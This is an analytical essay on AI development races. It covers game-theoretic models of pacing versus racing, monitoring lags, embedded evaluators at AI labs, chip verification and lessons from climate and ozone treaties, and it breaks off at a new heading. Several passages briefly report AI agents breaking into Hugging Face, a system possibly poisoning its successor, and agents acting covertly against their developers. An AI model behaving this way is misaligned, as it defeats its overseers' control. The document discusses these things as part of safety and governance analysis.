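Fudenberg and Koh say that the argument for an upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more than two firms, though they don't work out an example. If five firms shared the prize by the same rule, each would start with a fifth of it and have more to gain by pulling ahead. The gain from a small step would rise from 0.8 to 1.1, the upper limit from 3.5 to about 4.3, and the chance of disaster on the way there from 78 to 89 per cent. These figures are inferred from the formula, but they are consistent with the finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing fixed resources among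 more firms raises the risk.

The effect of more firms in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is less clear, and what follows is also an inference. If each additional rival reduced a firm's profits further, joint racing would be less attractive and the lower cutoff would fall. A firm would lose as much as before by slowing down alone, so the upper cutoff would not move. More firms would then widen the range of hazards at which pacing is possible but depends on what everyone expects, and there would be more firms whose expectations could be wrong.

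Differences between firms probably make pacing harder. The firms in the September model can start with different capabilities but are otherwise alike. Suppose racing raised one firm's profit at a rate of 3 instead of 2, perhaps because it had better access to customers. Its lower cutoff would be 0.5 × (3 − 1), or 1.0. At a hazard of 0.7, it would prefer that both firms raced, while its rival would prefer that both paced. Permanent pacing has to suit every firm, so the firm that gains most from racing can prevent it.

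### If firms don't know the hazard

The firms in both models know and agree on how the hazard depends on capability, but real developers disagree widely. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.7, the first will race, and the second will then do better by racing too. Firms might instead agree about the hazard but disagree about where the safety threshold is. Only the leader's capability counts, so the firm with the more optimistic estimate would decide how much danger both faced. Both inferences suggest that disagreement favours racing.

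Uncertainty about safety can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead firms to deploy potentially unsafe AI too early or too late. A firm may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, which becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. Or it may wait too long so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments at no risk to itself. But waiting to learn from rivals makes sense only if a firm can survive a rival's failure. This motive could slow the release of a product that might embarrass its maker, but it offers little protection against a disaster that nobody would survive.

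### If safety depends on capability

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety work advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In practice, slowing capability may slow safety work too, because researchers may need more capable models to study or to help with the research. If safety work advanced at a rate of only 0.2 when the firms paced, pacing would be worth 1/(3 − 0.2), or about 0.36. Racing is worth 0.37 at a hazard of 0.7, so both firms would prefer to race.

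A pause could instead speed up safety work by freeing researchers and chips that racing may take away from it. If safety then advanced at 0.8 while the firms paced, pacing would be worth 1/(3 − 0.8), or 0.45, and the firms would prefer it to racing even at a hazard of 0.3. Both calculations are inferences from the model, and their results depend heavily on whether companies would use the time they gained for safety.

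Safety work in the model also costs the firms nothing. If they had to pay for it, each would be tempted to leave it to the other, since the threshold is the same for both. They would do less safety work, and pacing would be slower and so harder to sustain.

### If a disaster costs more than profits

Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the end of a firm's own profits, but they note that firms which took wider losses into account would pace more readily. The difference could be large. In the example, a firm that paces is worth 12 years of current profit, so it would give up about six weeks' profit to avoid a one-off 1 per cent chance of disaster. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of around $10 million that US policymakers put on a life to calculate that people would pay $100,000 each, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid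 a 1 per cent risk of death.

Adding such a loss to the model can change the outcome even at the lowest hazard. If each firm also lost something in a disaster that it valued at more than eight times its yearly profit at the time, both would prefer joint pacing to joint racing at a hazard of 0.3. Since a court can't take more than the firm owns, the extra loss would have to be something its owners and managers cared about apart from the company, such as their own lives or other people's.

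However, the example assumes slow growth. With a unit of 30 years, racing raises a firm's own profit by less than 7 per cent a year. If racing raised profit ten times as fast, and a rival's racing did ten times as much harm, the cutoffs would be ten times as high, at about 17 and 33 per cent a year. Firms that thought only of profit would therefore tolerate a much higher risk of disaster in a booming industry before they slowed down. This is a strong reason to doubt that the profit motive alone would produce restraint in time.

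### If one firm can win for good

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading firm earns higher profits, but its rival stays in business and can catch up whenever the leader slows down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and it reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. The worse a catastrophe would be, the wider the range of conditions in which firms deploy despite expecting a loss. Waiting doesn't protect these firms from a rival's disaster, whereas the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can remove the danger by slowing down.

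If being overtaken meant losing everything, the leader would find it much harder to let its rival catch up. It would need to be nearly certain that the follower would limit its speed once they were level, because it might not be able to recover if the follower raced past. Letting a rival catch up is more plausible while several companies can sell competing models and none is close to a decisive breakthrough.

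## Seeing and trusting a rival's restraint

In the Fudenberg and Koh models discussed so far, firms see immediately what their rivals are doing. Real companies mostly see what their rivals have released, which may be well behind what those rivals have built. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 95 per cent of them were running an internal research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. A competitor judging OpenAI by its products could not have measured that model.

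### Racing out of sight

The last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a monitoring lag, *L*, the time it takes a developer's rivals to learn that it has changed speed. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm deploys a model a fixed time *L* after building it, and that its rival learns of the model only then. The firms start level and pacing. If one secretly starts to race, it gains 1 − *g* on its rival per unit of time, where *g* is the speed of safety work. By the time the rival notices and races too, the cheater is *L*(1 − *g*) ahead. Both then move at full speed, so the cheater keeps that lead permanently.

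Whether cheating benefits a firm depends on the hazard. Below the lower of the two cutoffs for pacing, pacing fails however short the lag, because each firm would rather race even if its rival noticed immediately. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold however long the lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that never gets caught. Between the cutoffs, pacing can hold only if the lag is no longer than some limit, *L*\*.

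The earlier example, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, a discount rate of 3 and *g* = 0.5, shows where the limit comes from. Pacing is worth 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.7, racing is worth 0.370 to a firm whose rival notices at once and 0.455 to one whose rival never notices. If the rival notices after a lag of *L*, racing is worth 0.455 − 0.084*e*^(−2.2*L*), which exceeds the value of pacing once *L* is above about 0.20.

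One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. As before, this is 30 years if firms discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The last column below shows how much more a cheater would be earning than its rival when the rival's response took effect.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | In years | Cheater's extra earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | None | – |
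| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5.9 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 | 149% |
| 1.0 or more | Any | Any | – |

Most of these limits look generous because companies usually release models within months of building them, but the example describes a slow industry. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limit at the equivalent of 0.7 would be seven months. That would mean discounting the future by 100 per cent a year, which seems absurd for an ordinary business but perhaps less so for one that expects the race to end soon. Near the lower cutoff, a few months of secrecy would exceed the limit even in the slow industry.

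The model also assumes that a hidden system does no harm and brings no benefit until its owner deploys it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a system internally, for example if the system tries to poison its successor. Danger before deployment gives a secret racer more reason to hesitate. But a hidden system that speeds up its owner's research makes secrecy more rewarding, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

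### When each waits for the other to stop

A firm that wants to slow down needs its rival to notice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and the danger ends once both firms have stopped, but a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, it keeps advancing, which takes profit from the firm that stopped and exposes both to disaster.

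The main example has a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1. If the unit of time is a year, that means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing. Racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 0.5 a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. Each firm gets the equivalent of 10 years' current profit if both stop now, and 1.18 years' if both race for ever.

With so much at stake, a firm that is sure its rival will follow gains by stopping first, as long as news of its decision takes less than 15 years on average to arrive. If the news takes longer, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, which it never is when firms can observe each other perfectly. At a lower hazard of 0.6, the limit would be seven years, because racing would be less harmful and a firm would gain less by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh also show that, under certain conditions, fast enough news limits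 how far firms can go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

Firms have less reason to trust each other's restraint if either might be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", but a firm that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. Stopping beside such a rival is worth 0.74 years' profit, compared with 1.18 for racing.

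Suppose a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firm can race for ever, or stop first and hope the rival follows. If the two have agreed on a time to stop, it can also stop at that time, or keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. The table gives the value of each of these four options in years of current profit, calculated from the paper's formulas.

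| Average delay of the news | Race for ever | Stop first | Stop at the agreed moment | Wait for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.18 | 0.89 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| 3 months | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.82 |

If news that a rival has stopped takes three years to arrive, waiting for proof means three more years of danger on average, so a willing firm does better to stop on the agreed date. If the news takes one year, the firm does better to wait. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops, and neither will go first because stopping first is worth less than racing. Shortening the delay from three years to one therefore removes the only way out of the race. Shortening it to three months creates another, because stopping first is then better than racing, and one firm can lead while the other follows. In this example, early stopping fails once the delay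 falls below about 2.3 years and becomes possible again below about seven months.

For a given delay, Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With medium trust, willing firms may stop together immediately or race for ever, and both are equilibria. Neither firm will go first.
- With high trust, a firm gains by going first if its rival is likely to hold out. Two willing firms may still fail to stop, but there is an upper limit on how likely that is.

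When each side learns quickly enough what the other has done, waiting for proof of restraint has so little downside that restraining at an agreed time requires more trust than going first. The middle range of trust, in which rivals would act at an agreed time but neither would go first, therefore disappears.

In the high zone, the highest possible chance that two willing firms race for ever is the square of a ratio. The ratio is the lowest odds of a willing rival that justify stopping first, divided by the odds the firms believe in. With a delay of three months, stopping first requires odds of 0.067. If the firms believe the odds are 0.09, which is the 8 per cent in the table, the chance of an endless race can be as high as 56 per cent. At even odds, it is below half of 1 per cent. Better information can't replace trust entirely, since stopping first requires a roughly 5 per cent chance of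 a willing rival even when news is instantaneous.

Faster news does damage here largely because stopping is permanent, so this result is not a general case against transparency. A company that can restart risks much less by pausing for a month to see whether others follow. In the model with a monitoring lag, where firms can change speed whenever they like, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. I think the lesson about the order of events still applies. If an agreement tells everyone to stop on the same day and check afterwards, everyone has a reason to wait for the check before stopping. It would be safer to settle in advance who moves first, or to slow down in small steps and verify each one.

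### When information about rivals raises the risk

Competitors may also learn how capable their rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how this knowledge affects the risk of a disaster. In their model, states race to deploy a dangerous military technology, and each must trade safety against performance. A disaster would affect them all.

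Revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but harder if they discover that they are close. A developer that learns it is two weeks behind could take the lead by skipping a month of safety tests, while one that learns it is two years behind gains little by doing so.

Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how decisive a small lead is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises the finding that public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. That exception covers the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which more information raised the risk because the slightest lead was enough to win.

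*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* also describes work by Stafford and Trager, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They found that if the leader is far enough ahead of a competitor, it has reason to share some of its technology in return for the competitor leaving the race. The bargain would require some way to check that the competitor had left.

An inspector could limit the harm by reporting only whether each company had kept to an agreed speed, without revealing how good its models were. Rivals would learn what they needed to keep the agreement going, but less about whether they could take the lead by breaking it.

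### What outsiders see before a release

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the monitoring lag was nearly over. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

A company may also control what outside evaluators publish about its models. In June, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model and its unedited reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report.

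METR had tried to look further inside AI companies in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026. The report assessed the risk that AI agents that companies used internally in February and March might act against their developers' intentions. Fudenberg and Koh cite it for the gap between internal and public capabilities. Apollo Research cites it for the point that the risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models. Tests of a released product would not reveal those procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

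The report came out about seven weeks after the period it covered, much sooner than most of the lag limits in the table would require. It is limited as a check on pacing because it concerns misbehaving agents, and a company could have excellent controls on its agents while racing as fast as possible. METR also used a questionnaire, so it relied at least partly on what companies chose to tell it.

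### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators station in large banks. Holland & Knight notes that a company can let evaluators in without coordinating with its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh mention that a firm could use such evaluators to reveal its progress before deployment, which would shorten or eliminate the monitoring lag.

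Anthropic and OpenAI have both started giving outside evaluators access, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

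OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic. The details come from Infobae, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

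| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Freely with pre-approved staff. If others get in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| Publishing what staff say | No separate rule reported | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
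| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but argues that the terms fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff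 who are not on the approved list.

The bigger gap for an agreement to slow down is that none of the four assessors is responsible for measuring how fast OpenAI is developing AI. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, and plans to test the company's monitoring separately. Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This work is worthwhile, and an assessor might well notice a sudden acceleration while doing it, but the terms don't oblige anyone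 to report it to a competitor.

The figures that would show a company's pace are among those it most wants to keep private. Anthropic lists information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and offers evaluators deep access partly to avoid publishing it. Such access could work quite well for checking limits on pace. METR now has a team at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping to a limit without passing on the underlying numbers, though neither has asked it to. OpenAI has since published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign. Such data give outsiders at least a rough idea of the speed of progress.

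Rivals have less reason to trust an evaluator that isn't independent of the company it assesses. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic is paying directly and which already ran a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The arrangements are also voluntary, so a company that decided to race could first restrict its evaluators' access. That restriction would warn its rivals if the evaluators were free to disclose it.

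### Checking chips and data centres

Governments are unlikely to let a rival country's inspectors work in their laboratories. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes what they might fear from cooperating even on safety: it could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than themselves, expose sensitive technology or give the rival an opening to do harm. International inspection is the last step in Amodei's proposal, and Holland & Knight calls that step the most distant and speculative.

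Checks on computing power are more promising because inspectors can learn something useful without reading anyone's research. Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, often months before it opens, and its electricity supply gives a rough upper limit on how much computing it can do. But inspectors can't tell from either whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

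In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect secret training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records, partly by repeating small stretches of training. The sample could be small. If 1 per cent of a country's chips held evidence of a secret run, inspectors who picked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

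That calculation works only for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit's scheme also requires tracking chips from the factory. If inspectors visited every three months, a secret run could go unnoticed for up to three months, or longer if the records were hard to check. The scheme would also miss gains from better algorithms.

Fisheries and climate agreements have the same trade-off between how much a check reveals and how many people will accept it. An observer on a fishing boat sees the catch as it comes aboard, including fish the crew throws back, but many fleets carry observers on only some trips, and crews may fish differently when one is watching. Under the Paris Agreement, governments report their own emissions every two years, using figures that can already be two years old. This schedule is tolerable for a gas that builds up over decades, but an AI developer could train several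 generations of models before such a report came out.

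## Who must take part in an agreement

Inspectors can check only those who have agreed to let them in. A state is bound only by the treaties it joins, and it can usually leave one by giving notice. Because no outside power can compel states to join or stay, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, studied such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He found in two models that they achieve little when many countries share a resource.

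### Why stable agreements stay small

Suppose each of ten identical states can supply one unit of restraint, such as a cut in pollution. Each unit benefits every state by 1, including its supplier, but the supplier gives up 2.5 to provide it. A state that acts alone loses 1.5, so none does. If all ten act, each gains 7.5 (10 − 2.5).

Suppose some of the states form a group that does whatever is best for its members together. A unit of restraint is worth 1 to each member, so it is worth at least 2.5 to the group only if the group has three or more members. With three, each member gains 0.5 and each of the seven outsiders gains 3. If a member left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and everyone would get 0, so all three prefer to stay. An outsider has no reason to join, because as a fourth member it would gain only 1.5 instead of 3.

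Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. If one state leaves a group of ten, the other nine still gain 6.5 each by continuing to cooperate, so they do, and the deserter gets 9. They could threaten to stop cooperating, as with a grim trigger, but carrying out the threat would hurt them too. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that the folk theorem ignores this difficulty because it assumes that the parties to a treaty can't renegotiate after a breach. In practice they often do. He found that two players can still sustain full cooperation when they are free to renegotiate, but three or more may not be able to.

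The size of the stable group depends on the cost of restraint.

| Cost of a unit | Stable group | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain per state if all ten act | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 30% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 80% |

Most states join when full cooperation would gain little, but few join when it would gain a lot. Adding states makes matters worse. With a hundred states and a cost of 2.5, the stable group still has three members and achieves only 3 per cent of the possible gain.

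Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reports that almost all studies of climate agreements find coalitions to be "either small or shallow". In his own simple model, where each further cut in emissions costs more than the last, ten identical countries split into five pairs. Their carbon price is a fifth of the ideal one, compared with a tenth without any cooperation, though the exact numbers depend on the example.

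A shallow treaty can look like a success because every country signs it and keeps its promises, having promised little more than it would have done anyway. Barrett mentions such modest promises as one possible explanation for states' excellent record of complying with treaties.

Some theorists have found exceptions to this pattern, where large agreements are stable even when there is a lot to gain. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* found that stable agreements can be much larger when countries trade with each other, but that the larger membership did not bring correspondingly deeper cuts.

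### What a penalty can do

In the example with a cost of 2.5, a state that leaves a group of four or more saves 2.5 but loses the 1 it gained from its own restraint, so it comes out 1.5 ahead. A penalty of slightly more than 1.5 on every state outside the group would therefore make cooperation among all ten states stable and raise each state's gain to 7.5.

If the members impose the penalty themselves, its size may depend on how many there are. Suppose each member can reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.2 by refusing to trade with it. A state that left a group of ten would lose 1.8 because of the nine remaining members, so it stays. But a group of seven can impose only 1.4, and outsiders would rather accept that loss than join. The agreement needs eight members before the next state gains by joining. Penalties of this kind turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game more like a stag hunt, in which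 states join if they expect enough others to.

The same penalty can also deter members from cheating. Barrett reasons that a cheating member would at worst behave as if it had never joined, so a threat that keeps countries in the treaty should be enough to make them comply.

### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used a penalty like this to protect the ozone layer. It banned members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, and products containing them, with non-members. The treaty could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the first to join did not risk being left in a small group. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says the threat was believable because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. Members never had to carry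 out the threat. When Russia seemed likely to break its commitments in the 1990s, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, which also worked.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries later deadlines and a fund to cover their costs, to which richer members had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Circumstances were also unusually favourable, because substitutes were fairly cheap and the companies that made the ozone-depleting chemicals were the best placed to sell the replacements.

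The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, about 5 per cent below 1990 levels on average. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could cancel out this penalty by demanding a looser limit for that period before agreeing to take part. A country could also leave, as Canada did. Canada had promised a 6 per cent cut, but by 2005 its emissions had risen by 25 per cent. It announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

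Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own pledge and reports on its progress. Other governments can review the reports but can't punish anyone for missing a target. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, reports that Nordhaus expected both Kyoto and Paris to accomplish little because of their weak incentives.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in the chemicals and products containing them | None | None |
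| Participation | Every member of the United Nations | The United States never ratified it, and developing countries had no limits | Nearly every country, though the United States has left twice |
| Effect | Use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent | Members' emissions were perhaps 7 per cent lower than without it, while world emissions kept rising | Expected warming has fallen, partly for other reasons |

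The figure for Kyoto comes from Nada Maamoun's *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (2019), which compared members' emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the treaty. For Paris, the United Nations Environment Programme calculated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and that fully meeting the pledges would lead to between 2.3 and 2.5°C. Before the agreement, forecasts were between 3 and 3.5°C. Solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in those years, so not all of the drop is due to the agreement.

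If the Paris Agreement caused even part of that improvement, pledge and review did more than the theory of free riding suggests. But it worked slowly, and countries had a cheaper technology to switch to, whereas AI developers have no obvious substitute for capability.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus looked for a penalty that countries would be willing to impose. Members of his proposed club would agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Many sanctions hurt both sides, but in standard trade models a small tariff benefits the country that charges it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers.

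The table gives his example of the US decision when the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries are already members. The figures are yearly gains or losses in billions of 2011 dollars.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

He then simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough to bring them all in. At $50, it took a 5 per cent tariff to achieve more than 90 per cent of the possible gain. At $100, not even a 10 per cent tariff brought in everyone. At moderate tariffs, the world's average carbon price was then lower than with a club price of $50, because most countries chose to pay the tariff when cutting emissions that much would have cost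 them more. When he started with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the group always collapsed.

These results assume that non-members don't retaliate and that trade law changes to allow the tariffs. Nordhaus treats the club as an illustration rather than a finished proposal, and warns of the danger to world trade. Retaliation is a real possibility: when the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2025, China imposed its own tariffs and restricted exports of rare earth metals.

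An AI club would probably resemble the $100 case, because members would have to give up a great deal. In Nordhaus's example, a 4 per cent tariff makes joining worth about $52 billion a year more to the United States. That is small compared with the $725 billion that four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A government that expected AI to determine which country led the world would be unlikely to change its plans because of a small tariff.

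### One outsider at the frontier

The climate responds to total emissions, so a treaty that leaves out one polluter still does some good. The danger from AI depends more on whoever is furthest ahead. Smallpox may be a closer comparison, because every country had to eliminate the disease before the world could be rid of it. Barrett calls such cases weakest-link problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

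In the ten-state example, suppose instead that restraint is worth 10 to each state if all ten practise it and nothing if even one does not. Each state still gives up 2.5 by holding back. If all ten do so, each gains 7.5. A state that leaves gets 0, because its leaving ends the benefit for everyone, so it gains nothing by free riding. But if one state never joins, the other nine each lose 2.5 by holding back. An agreement would be hard to start but easier to keep, as in a stag hunt. It would still break down if a state thought racing alone was worth more than 7.5 to it.

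The agreement would need every developer at the frontier, but at first it could leave out those far behind. If all the leading developers were in the United States and China, two governments might be enough. That would be a great advantage, because Barrett found that cooperation becomes much harder with a third player.

How long the agreement could leave out the others depends on how far behind they are. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The open-weight gap is smaller partly because some of the leading open-weight models were American. Both estimates predate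 the models of late 2026, so the gaps may have changed.

Suppose an outsider is seven months behind and keeps developing as fast as the leaders used to. If the leaders pause, it catches up in seven months. If they continue at half speed, it takes 14 months, and at 80 per cent of full speed it takes 35. It might take longer if it has fewer chips, or if it has been learning from the leaders' models and would have less to copy once they slowed down. It might catch up sooner if the leaders' engineers left to join it.

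The members could agree to speed up again if an outsider came within, say, three months of them. This would protect their lead, but if everyone could predict when an outsider would get that close, restraint might break down earlier, as cooperation does in a game with a known last round.

Open-weight models cause a further problem because developers can't recall them. Even if a developer later joins an agreement, people can still run the models it has already released and remove their safeguards. Most of those people couldn't train a more capable model, so an agreement on the pace of development could leave them out. It would still need rules on which models developers may release, because a released model gives every rival a better starting point. An agreement to prevent misuse would be much harder, since it would have to cover everyone with enough computing power to run the models.

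New companies could also enter the race, and would have more reason to if the leaders slowed down. The cost of chips keeps most of them out for now, but better algorithms lower that barrier every year.

### The United States and China

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models the race between the two countries. It starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated dealings and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

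Repetition helped cooperation in the basic repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Root's result is a reason not to rely on it when one side might disable the other before the next round. His case for cooperation depends on both governments believing that they share the danger. He also envisions the two leading powers trying to stop the technology from spreading, which other countries might see as an attempt to protect that lead.

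Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks neither the United States nor China can accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States has most of the leading companies and could regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its training methods. International bodies lack the power to overrule either country, and many other governments care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than coordinating.

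This account of the politics seems right, but both obstacles are smaller than they appear. American law can't slow a Chinese developer, so a US government that feared one would have a reason to want a treaty. Checks on chips and electricity use don't require access to model weights. Waiting for a crisis would also be a poor plan if the first serious accident could be irreversible.

Chinese critics have attacked Amodei's September proposal as a club that excludes China. They have some grounds, since the proposal starts with evaluators inside companies and coordination among those companies, and leaves global cooperation for last. Amodei's supporters could reply that companies have to start where they can, and that China is more likely to slow down if American developers have already accepted limits. But China has little reason to treat rules as fair if it had no part in writing them. Barrett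 raised the same objection to climate sanctions, asking who should decide what a country ought to do and how to punish it. And if Chinese developers are only months behind, a club without them can delay frontier development only briefly.

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both sides, except that the US calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also aim to share good ways of testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

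The clearest result of the Shenzhen meeting was about weapons, but it rests on the American account. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included this. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi put their narrower understanding about human control of nuclear weapons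 in writing.

Trump also said both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but at the press conference where he announced "joint guardrails" he said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). By early December, neither government had announced any limit on how fast its companies may develop AI. The incident channel could still be valuable, because it would let one country explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. A promise about military use requires little sacrifice from either country and does not slow the race, as the theory predicts for an agreement without penalties.

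### Chips as a reason to join

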